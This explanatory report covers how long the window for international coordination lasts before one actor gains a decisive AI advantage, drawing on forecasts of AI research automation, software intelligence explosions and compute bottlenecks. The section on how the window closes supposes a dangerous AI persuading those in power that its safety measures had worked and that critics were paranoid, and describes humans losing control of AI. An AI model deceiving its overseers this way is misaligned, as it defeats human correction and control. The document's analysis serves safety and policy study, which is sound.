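# How long the window for coordination lasts before a decisive AI advantage

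## What is the coordination window, and what opens and closes it?

Companies that build advanced AI now use it to write code, run experiments and suggest ways to train the next generation of systems. Many researchers expect AI to take over this work entirely. Progress could then speed up sharply, because each improvement in AI would also make it better at developing its successors. If one company or country pulled far enough ahead during such a period, the others might no longer be able to influence what it did. Companies and countries that want common rules, such as limits on training or mutual inspections, would have to agree on them before then.

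The coordination window is the time available to reach an agreement on AI. It opens when coordination becomes urgent and closes when coordination can no longer change the outcome. Analysts have to decide which events mark the opening and the close, and reasonable analysts choose differently.

A hypothetical example shows how much the window's length depends on which events open and close it. AI begins to speed up AI research in month 0, and governments accept that the danger is real in month 24. One state gains military dominance in month 30 and economic dominance in month 60. The window is 60 months if it runs from the first speed-up to economic dominance, but only 6 if it runs from governments' acceptance of the danger to military dominance. If everything happened twice as fast, these windows would shrink to 30 and 3 months, a smaller change than the tenfold difference between the two definitions.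 But governments may not speed up along with AI. If they still took 24 months to accept the danger and military dominance came in month 15, dominance would come 9 months before acceptance, and there would be no window under the second definition.

Published estimates show the same pattern. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson estimated how suddenly AI would transform the economy. Davidson's best guess was that it would take 3 years to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the best guess was 5 years. Going from AI that matches human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to AI that far surpasses them would take less than a year. Davidson called the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". A few isolated successes, such as driverless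 vehicles, could account for 5%, and by 50% the transformation might already be under way. The figures predate today's systems, but they all come from one author using one framework, and they differ because their start and end points differ.

### Capability milestones

Dating these events requires names for levels of ability. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by a forecasting group, separates two skills that AI research needs, coding and research taste. Research taste means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The plain definitions of the first two milestones below come from later posts by the same group. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher.

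| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test used in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | In a present-day company, using 5% of its computing power, the AI alone is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI | The AI passes the coding test and, using 1% of the company's computing power, matches the research taste of a staff whose every member is as good as the top researcher |
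| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | The AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | The AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI's margin over the best humans is twice their margin over the median professional |

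The model also includes a Superintelligent AI Researcher, which is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and median human researchers. In these terms, takeoff is roughly the period from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence.

The first two milestones concern only AI research. An AI could reach both and still be mediocre at diplomacy or weapons design, and the group calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough". The difference matters because research ability drives the earliest events that open the window, while most of the events that close it depend on what AI can do in the wider world.

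### What could open the window

The earliest the window might open is when AI measurably speeds up AI research. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR would not be surprised if the overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, but even 1.3 would be a speed-up, so by this test the window is probably already open, at least inside one company.

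A Superhuman AI Researcher would be a later and more dramatic marker. A company that had one could continue its research without human researchers, so the supply of talented people would no longer limit it. But this milestone may come too late to mark the start of the window. Lifland and colleagues think it will likely arrive in 2027, and they want a pause or a substantial slowdown before it does. They argue that companies are not on track to make such a system pursue the goals its developers intend, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and maybe the trained model itself.

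A serious incident could open the window politically, whatever the state of the technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a series of alarming episodes convinces American leaders that events are slipping out of control. Because analysts keep warning that China would exploit any unilateral restraint, the president proposes a joint regulatory regime, and China agrees. The scenario assumes that American leaders act wisely and focuses on making China's consent believable. That is fair for a scenario, but it leaves open whether real incidents would persuade anyone, and nobody can predict when they would occur.

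An agreement between rivals ultimately requires both governments to accept the danger. If the window opens with that acceptance, it opens only when the slower government is convinced. Of the events that could mark the opening, this one is the most likely to come last, so analysts who start from it tend to find little time for coordination.

Many people inside the companies think the technical opening is close. By September 2026, 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement from that July. They include Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories write that the world's leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They also write that competition presses every company and country not to slow down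 alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately keep AI development below its maximum speed. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

The statement is hard to dismiss as evidence of what insiders believe, since several signatories direct the research in question. It is weaker evidence about dates. The signatories write "could be close", concede that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict, and ask only for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. They also chose to sign, so their number does not show what their colleagues think. The statement's effect on others may matter as much as its value as evidence. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary, and governments are more likely to accept a danger that developers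 have jointly acknowledged.

### What could close it

The most familiar way for the window to close is for one actor to gain what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the definition that Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an actor has this advantage when its lead in technology and other means is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition requires only the ability to dominate, whether or not the holder goes on to form a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A restrained holder might keep its promises and share power, but its rivals could no longer make it do so, and any agreement would depend on its goodwill.

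Military dominance is the obvious route to such an advantage. Forethought, a research organisation, examines an economic route, in which the leading country grows faster and faster until it produces more than 99% of the world's output. The country would not need to attack anyone or break any international norm, so a treaty against aggression would not stop it.

The economic route also makes the closing date harder to see. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, defines its title term as a state of competition in which the gap between leader and follower keeps widening until the follower cannot catch up. The advantage lies in the feedback that widens the gap, and no particular market share or model score marks its arrival. Once the feedback takes hold, RAND considers falling behind "essentially permanent", even though the follower may still look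 competitive at that point. The window may therefore close well before anyone is economically dominant. RAND's simulations also show that a follower gains far more by acting while the gap is small, so an agreement loses value throughout the window. A companion post, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, points out that even if rivals' best models converged, the gaps in deployment and infrastructure could remain.

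Some researchers doubt that anyone would get so far ahead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued this in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with an edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong objection to the idea that a small company could take over, but it is weaker for a large country, because the United States already has about a quarter of world output and a threefold gain that nobody else shared would put it level with all other countries combined.

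The window can also close because humans lose control of AI, whichever country built it. In the 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo defines the "point of no return" as the date when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo expects it to come before any visible takeover, perhaps when a dangerous system is deployed or finishes training, perhaps years earlier. Such a system might only have to convince those in power that its safety measures had worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid, a position that many respected humans would already hold. Kokotajlo also thinks people are more likely to lose influence gradually than on a single day. The essay draws a parallel with European empires, which dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, although world output did not start growing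 much faster until around 1850. Kokotajlo admits that the parallel is loose, but it shows that a decisive shift in power can come a century or more before economic statistics reflect it.

The window could also close through lock-in, in which a regime or a set of rules becomes practically impossible to reverse even though nobody has won the AI race.

Some people hope that AI systems which follow their operators' intentions will help humanity bargain its way to good outcomes. For that to work, the systems have to provide the help, and the parties have to use it, before any of these endings closes the window. The systems might find terms that every side prefers, or check that each side keeps to them. Forethought mentions the possibility that countries could use AI to make binding promises to one another, which has long been difficult in diplomacy. But an AI able to design an inspection scheme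 that two rival governments both trust may be close in ability to one that gives its owner a decisive lead, and once a decisive lead exists the weaker side has little left to trade. People also need time to act on good advice, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would force decisions on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for".

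### Timelines, takeoff and the lead

People arguing about how much time is left often confuse three quantities. A timeline is the time from today until powerful AI arrives. Takeoff length is the time AI then takes to go from roughly human level at AI research to far beyond human ability. The lead is how many months a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability.

A timeline that forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 does not settle how soon superintelligence follows. Outcomes in the AI Futures Project's simulations range from superintelligence arriving within months to progress stalling until more computing power is available. A lead is a separate measure of how far one developer is ahead of its rivals. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an analysis that puts the best Chinese models about 4 months behind the leader on an index of benchmark scores, though its authors suspect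 that the index understates the gap.

Comparing the lead with the length of takeoff gives a rough idea of whether one project can get far ahead of the others. A project with a 4-month lead finishes a 2-month takeoff before its rival starts. If takeoff lasts 4 years, the two are in takeoff together for 44 of the leader's 48 months. But Grace, summarising Bostrom, notes that if progress accelerates during takeoff, a project that started just behind can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

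How timelines affect the window depends on which event opens it. The months until a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives are part of the window if it opened when AI began to speed up research, but they are only time to prepare if it opens with that arrival.

The window could be short even if powerful AI arrives late. In the AI Futures Project's simulations and Davidson's framework, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff. Kokotajlo is unsure that this link holds, because if powerful AI comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

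Since August 2026, the group has also made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Calculating a window from those forecasts therefore means assuming that no government or company deliberately slows AI down.

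## How fast could AI improve itself once it automates AI research?

If nobody slows AI down, the length of takeoff depends largely on how quickly AI systems can improve AI software once they have taken over the research from people. Software here means everything except the chips, including model designs, training methods and data, and the tools that let a finished model do useful work. New chips take months or years to design and manufacture, but a company can run better software on the chips it already owns, so the fastest takeoff scenarios rely on software alone.

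### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has AI that can do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can run hundreds of thousands of copies, and perhaps millions within a few years. If some of these automated researchers find a way to halve the computing power each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many, or the company can use the savings to train a more capable model. Either way, the company has more or better automated researchers to look for the next improvement.

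Diminishing returns slow AI's self-improvement, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each one takes more work than the last. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a toy example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the work keeps growing at that rate, every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Progress speeds up only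 if the work needed for a doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

Eth and Davidson express this with a returns parameter, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, and a doubling of software is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. In the toy example, r is about 0.6 when progress slows and about 1.7 when it speeds up.

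The pace of progress follows from r. To double software once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/r, so each doubling takes that many times as much work as the last. The workforce has also doubled, which halves the time the work takes:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and when r is below 1, each takes more. The table shows how long 20 doublings, roughly a millionfold gain, would take if the first took one month, the number of chips stayed fixed and software could keep improving without limit.

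| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.4 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 8.3 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 90 years |

The formula stops being realistic in the extreme rows. At r = 2, the twentieth doubling would take about an hour, and nobody could train and test a new model that quickly. At r = 0.7, the twentieth doubling alone would take more than 23 years, but the first five would take only ten months and make software about 30 times better, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to a year of today's progress from software and hardware together. Even a slowing loop could therefore add that much progress to AI that can already do all the work of human AI researchers.

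### Estimating the returns

Researchers estimate r from human work because nobody can yet observe it in a fully automated laboratory. They compare how often software efficiency has doubled with how often research effort has doubled. Eth and Davidson rely most on an estimate for image recognition by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures leave out some gains, such as better fine-tuning after the main training run and entirely new abilities. Including those gains, Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which a software-only loop would not have.

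Davidson and Thomas Houlden reach a figure of 1.2 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy discoveries that each larger generation of hardware has opened up. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for the progress that people will have made by 2030. The adjustments first nearly triple the measured value and then cut the result by 70%, so the final figure depends at least as much on judgement as on data.

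A newer estimate is even closer to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research ability as a single quantity. If it were a single quantity, a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on tasks that AI already performs, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, AI has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both are above 1.

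Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Most of the uncertainty about efficiency comes from poor data on how quickly it has improved. Some sources imply that the computing power needed for a given result falls by less than 10% a year, and others that it falls by more than two-thirds. The estimate leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. It also leaves out the possibility of an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any human, which makes one look less likely than it should.

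### How much progress could fit into a year

To turn such estimates into a forecast, Davidson and Houlden simulate a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This is a lower bar than a Superhuman AI Researcher, because the systems only have to match the staff they replace. They assume that the company gets no more chips and doesn't pause to check that the new systems are safe or legal. The results depend largely on three uncertain inputs.

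| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns, r, at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 orders of magnitude |

The estimate of the initial speed-up draws on surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model. Most of these methods gave figures between 10 and 28, and Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value to be cautious. To estimate the distance to the limits, they compare the computing power needed to train such an AI with what a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, then guess how much a learning system could improve on the brain. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit, so even a fast explosion eventually slows.

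The estimates come from a Monte Carlo simulation because nobody knows the right inputs. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates how progress would unfold, and repeats this many times. The share of runs with a given outcome is the estimated probability of that outcome.

| Progress at the recent rate | Within 1 year | Within 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
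| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

The "recent rate" includes gains from both chips and software. They assume software has supplied about half of those gains, so fitting three years of progress into one without new chips requires six years' worth of software progress. For scale, three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from ChatGPT.

Unlike the simple formula, the simulation assumes that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research, because they duplicate some of each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden guess that the pace rises by only about 23%, or a factor of 2 to the power 0.3. The exponent in the formula then becomes 0.3 × (1/r − 1), so progress speeds up or slows down more gently. If the first doubling takes one month and there is no upper limit, 20 doublings take about 9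 months at r = 2, 15 months at r = 1.2 and a little over 4 years at r = 0.7. The slowest case takes six times as long as the fastest, compared with more than 300 times as long under the simple formula.

With the brake, software would double about 15 times in the first year at r = 1.2 and about 8 times at r = 0.7, but even 8 doublings would make it more than 200 times better. The initial speed-up is uncertain by a factor of 16, so over the first few months it could matter more than whether r is above or below 1. Negotiators could therefore have very little time even if the loop is too weak for an explosion.

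The exact percentages are not very reliable, and Davidson and Houlden say that at most one significant figure should be taken seriously. They obtained the range for r by multiplying and dividing their middle value by three. When they sample that range evenly on a logarithmic scale, 58% of the draws are above 1, so the chance that progress accelerates follows almost directly from the choice of range. If both ends were half as high, only 27% of the draws would be above 1. The estimate of the distance to the limits is even harder to defend, because one component, the gain from better learning material, could be anywhere from 3-fold to 300-fold. This uncertainty matters most for the chance of ten years' progress in one year, which requires the explosion to continue for a long time before it reaches a limit.

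In a second version of the simulation, AI gradually speeds up research over the five years before full automation. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changes, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to about 30%, partly because this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

### The shortage of chips for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra thinking can make up for limited computing power.

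Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* presents the objection with a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, in this case thinking and computing power. One parameter describes how well each input can substitute for the other. At a value of −0.2, a mild bottleneck, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That would rule out an endless explosion but would hardly help negotiators, since a year's worth of software progress would still take just 12 days. The limit falls quickly as the bottleneck gets worse. If the formula gives both inputs equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 4 times at −0.5 and 2 times at −1.

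Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing power and researchers can replace each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more computing power per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. They found that a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing power went with 2.6% more computing power per researcher. Anything above 1% means the inputs are close enough substitutes for an intelligence explosion to be possible.

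But Whitfill and Wu got the opposite answer when they counted experiments instead of computing power. The largest models have grown so much that an experiment close to their size takes far more computing power than it used to. Measured this way, the figure was about zero, which means extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. So the same 27 data points, one per company per year, support both sides of the debate.

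The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If the ratio has changed much over time, the second result could be badly wrong.

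Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power an experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers could also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers might also choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes in them before they run, and stop them once the result was clear.

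This reply works only if small experiments are informative enough. Better software also lets a company train a larger frontier model on the same chips, so the number of experiments it can run at full frontier scale does not increase. Tadepalli cites an analysis of a roughly 7,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depended on the scale of training accounted for a factor of 2,700, and everything else for less than a factor of three. With a fixed number of chips, researchers might therefore run out of improvements much sooner than the historical trend suggests. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found so many improvements for large-scale training because computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

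Much of the disagreement is over how much to lower r to account for fixed computing power. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. If that share reflects its importance to research, holding computing power fixed cuts the returns to a third, which puts all their estimates of r below 1. Davidson and Houlden cut theirs by only a quarter at the same step, from 4 to 3. They argue that the number of experiments near frontier scale has not grown in recent years, so researchers would lose less than the growth in chips suggests. With a threefold cut and their other adjustments unchanged, their final value would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

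Ho and Whitfill want companies or researchers to test this directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Until someone does, the evidence does not justify confidence that a software explosion will happen or that it won't.

### The time it takes to train a model

Training a new leading model takes about three months. If every improvement had to wait for a full training run, AI could not go through many generations in a year, however quickly it found new ideas.

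Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of building larger models. For example, after a 30-fold gain, they could train a model in a third of the time and still have a 10-fold gain left to make it better. They can also improve finished models through fine-tuning and better tools, which takes much less time. Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of shortening training by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. This changed the odds of three or ten years' progress in one year by no more than about two percentage points.

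The result assumes that companies can keep shortening training runs without making the models much worse, and nobody has tried this at anything like the necessary speed. Training time makes the most extreme forecasts unlikely. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took seriously the idea that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, consider this very unlikely, and note that takeoff lasts months in a standard model even with very aggressive assumptions.

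### Is the loop already strong enough?

AI already does part of the research that improves it. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without additional staff or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They calculate that the loop becomes self-sustaining once each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

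The available data suggest that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating on its own. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain amounts to only 9% per point. This is compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, because a weaker loop can still make research faster.

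The gap between 9% and the 15% threshold is smaller than it looks. The 9% is an average, and the most recent points have probably raised productivity more than earlier ones. The 15% also assumes returns to research of about 1. If returns were 2, the threshold would be about 8%, and the loop would already be strong enough.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not improve every ability equally. AI learns fastest where it can easily check its results, as in programming and mathematics, and many improvements to AI software are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that a narrow acceleration in such tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then reach the research milestones quickly while its effects on the economy lagged behind, and the coordination window might stay open longer than the pace of research suggests. But automated researchers might discover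 how to make AI learn new tasks from very little data, and narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

### Slower loops through chips

If software alone cannot sustain an explosion, AI could still speed up its own development by improving the supply of chips. Davidson and colleagues describe two such loops. In one, AI takes over the chip industry's research and design. In the other, AI and robots build and run the factories, and even mine the raw materials. Adding these loops to the software loop gives three types of intelligence explosion.

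| Type | What AI automates | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training new models, about 3 months | About 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | Also chip research and design | Updating factories and producing new chips, many months | About 75% | 18 orders of magnitude |
| Full-stack | Also chip production | Building new factories, years | About 90% | 23 orders of magnitude |

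The probabilities are rough and ignore human obstacles such as regulation and war. They rise from row to row because more chips remove the bottleneck that could stop the software loop, and because robots that can build more robots and factories can keep expanding production. The slower types of explosion are therefore more likely. An r below 1 for software would probably delay an explosion until AI had transformed the chip industry, rather than prevent it.

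In a gradual scenario, progress would start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speed up over the following years as AI took over more of the industry. Davidson and colleagues also find a bumpy scenario plausible, in which software improves about a thousandfold in a burst, slows down, and speeds up again only once chip production catches up. Governments that failed to agree during the burst might get a second chance during the slowdown, unless the burst had already given one side a decisive lead. The rapid scenario would have no slowdown, because software would improve at least a millionfold within months and the resulting AI would shorten the delays in chip production.

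The slower loops would also give more countries bargaining power. A company could run a software explosion on chips it already had, most likely in the United States. An explosion that needed better chips would depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed many more factories would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, including China.

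## How many months do current forecasts leave between the milestones?

The AI Futures Project turns estimates like these into dates, using a model that simulates a leading company's progress from today's AI to superintelligence. Three of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, each run the model with their own inputs and then adjust the results using their judgement. In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

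### From coding to superintelligence in three stages

The model first predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive. In the original version, AI Futures Project extended the trend in METR's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The forecasters then guessed how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace a company's coders. Kokotajlo guessed three years of human work. By April 2026 he had cut that to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

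In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added a method that depends less on this guess. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that uplift would be about 20 when an Automated Coder arrived. Uplift minus 1 would therefore take just over four doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development, and Kokotajlo's final forecast put the arrival about six months earlier.

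The current productivity gain from AI is uncertain. A METR study found that AI multiplied developers' productivity by 1.04 to 1.2, far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. But METR thought its estimate was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. At the start of this stage, AI can write the code for any experiment, but the company still has to choose good experiments and find the chips to run them. The length of the stage depends on how much the shortage of chips slows research, how good AI's research taste already is, and how quickly it improves. In August Halstead cited preliminary results suggesting that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If that held for research in general, this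 stage could be short.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The fastest takeoffs happen when better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research quicker than the last. Taste alone had this effect in 38% of simulations with Lifland's December 2025 inputs. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved, and the company would need more chips to prevent this slowdown.

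### How the forecasts moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed fast-takeoff scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. To get those dates, the group estimated how long people alone would need to go from each milestone to the next, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

*AI 2027* describes a faster scenario than most of its authors expected. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028, and other authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating it as an 80th-percentile scenario for speed, with about a fifth of possible futures being faster.

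With Lifland's median inputs, the December 2025 model moved the date for full automation of coding from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from expecting less help from AI before that point. The older model left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI systems would speed up that research. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and revised inputs each added about a year.

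During 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again, at first because AI's coding time horizon was doubling faster than the group had assumed. The table shows each forecaster's median date for an Automated Coder, with the 10th to 90th percentile range for the August forecasts.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
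| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

The medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier in April. In August, however, the group made the simulated takeoff somewhat slower. A company in the simulation now has to train a model before it benefits from software improvements, which previously took effect immediately.

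### The gap between two medians is not the median gap

In August, Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027 for an Automated Coder and about the end of 2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Those dates are about 13 months apart, but the median of the gap itself could be very different, as an example with three equally likely imaginary futures shows.

| Future | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Gap |
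|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Middle | 2029 | 2039 | 10 years |
| Late | 2033 | 2034 | 1 year |
| Median of the column | 2029 | 2034 | 1 year |

The median dates are five years apart, but the gap is only one year in two of the three simulated futures. A forecaster has to measure the gap within each future and then take the median of those gaps.

In December 2025 Lifland directly estimated the gap between an Automated Coder and superintelligence, giving a 30% chance that it would be under a year and a 60% chance that it would be under three. This puts the median between one and three years. The model's own probabilities were 26% and 43%, but Lifland raised both because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment towards faster takeoffs, and also assumes that research taste improves about 30% faster than Lifland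 assumes.

Halstead's August forecast covers the gap between an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. To allow for faster chip production, Halstead gave each simulation a maximum gap of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. The forecast therefore gives at least a 25% chance of a gap of two years or less, and at least a 50% chance of five years or less. To allow for delays that a tidy mathematical model would miss, Halstead also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum gap of six months.

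These averages probably overstate the gap if AI automates coding soon. In December, 17% of all simulations had a self-improvement loop at least as strong as the one behind *AI 2027*, but the share was 35% among simulations in which coding automation arrived in 2027. A government preparing for early coding automation should therefore plan for a shorter takeoff than the overall forecast implies.

### What METR found at Anthropic

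METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 members of Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI use for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

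The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is equivalent to about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

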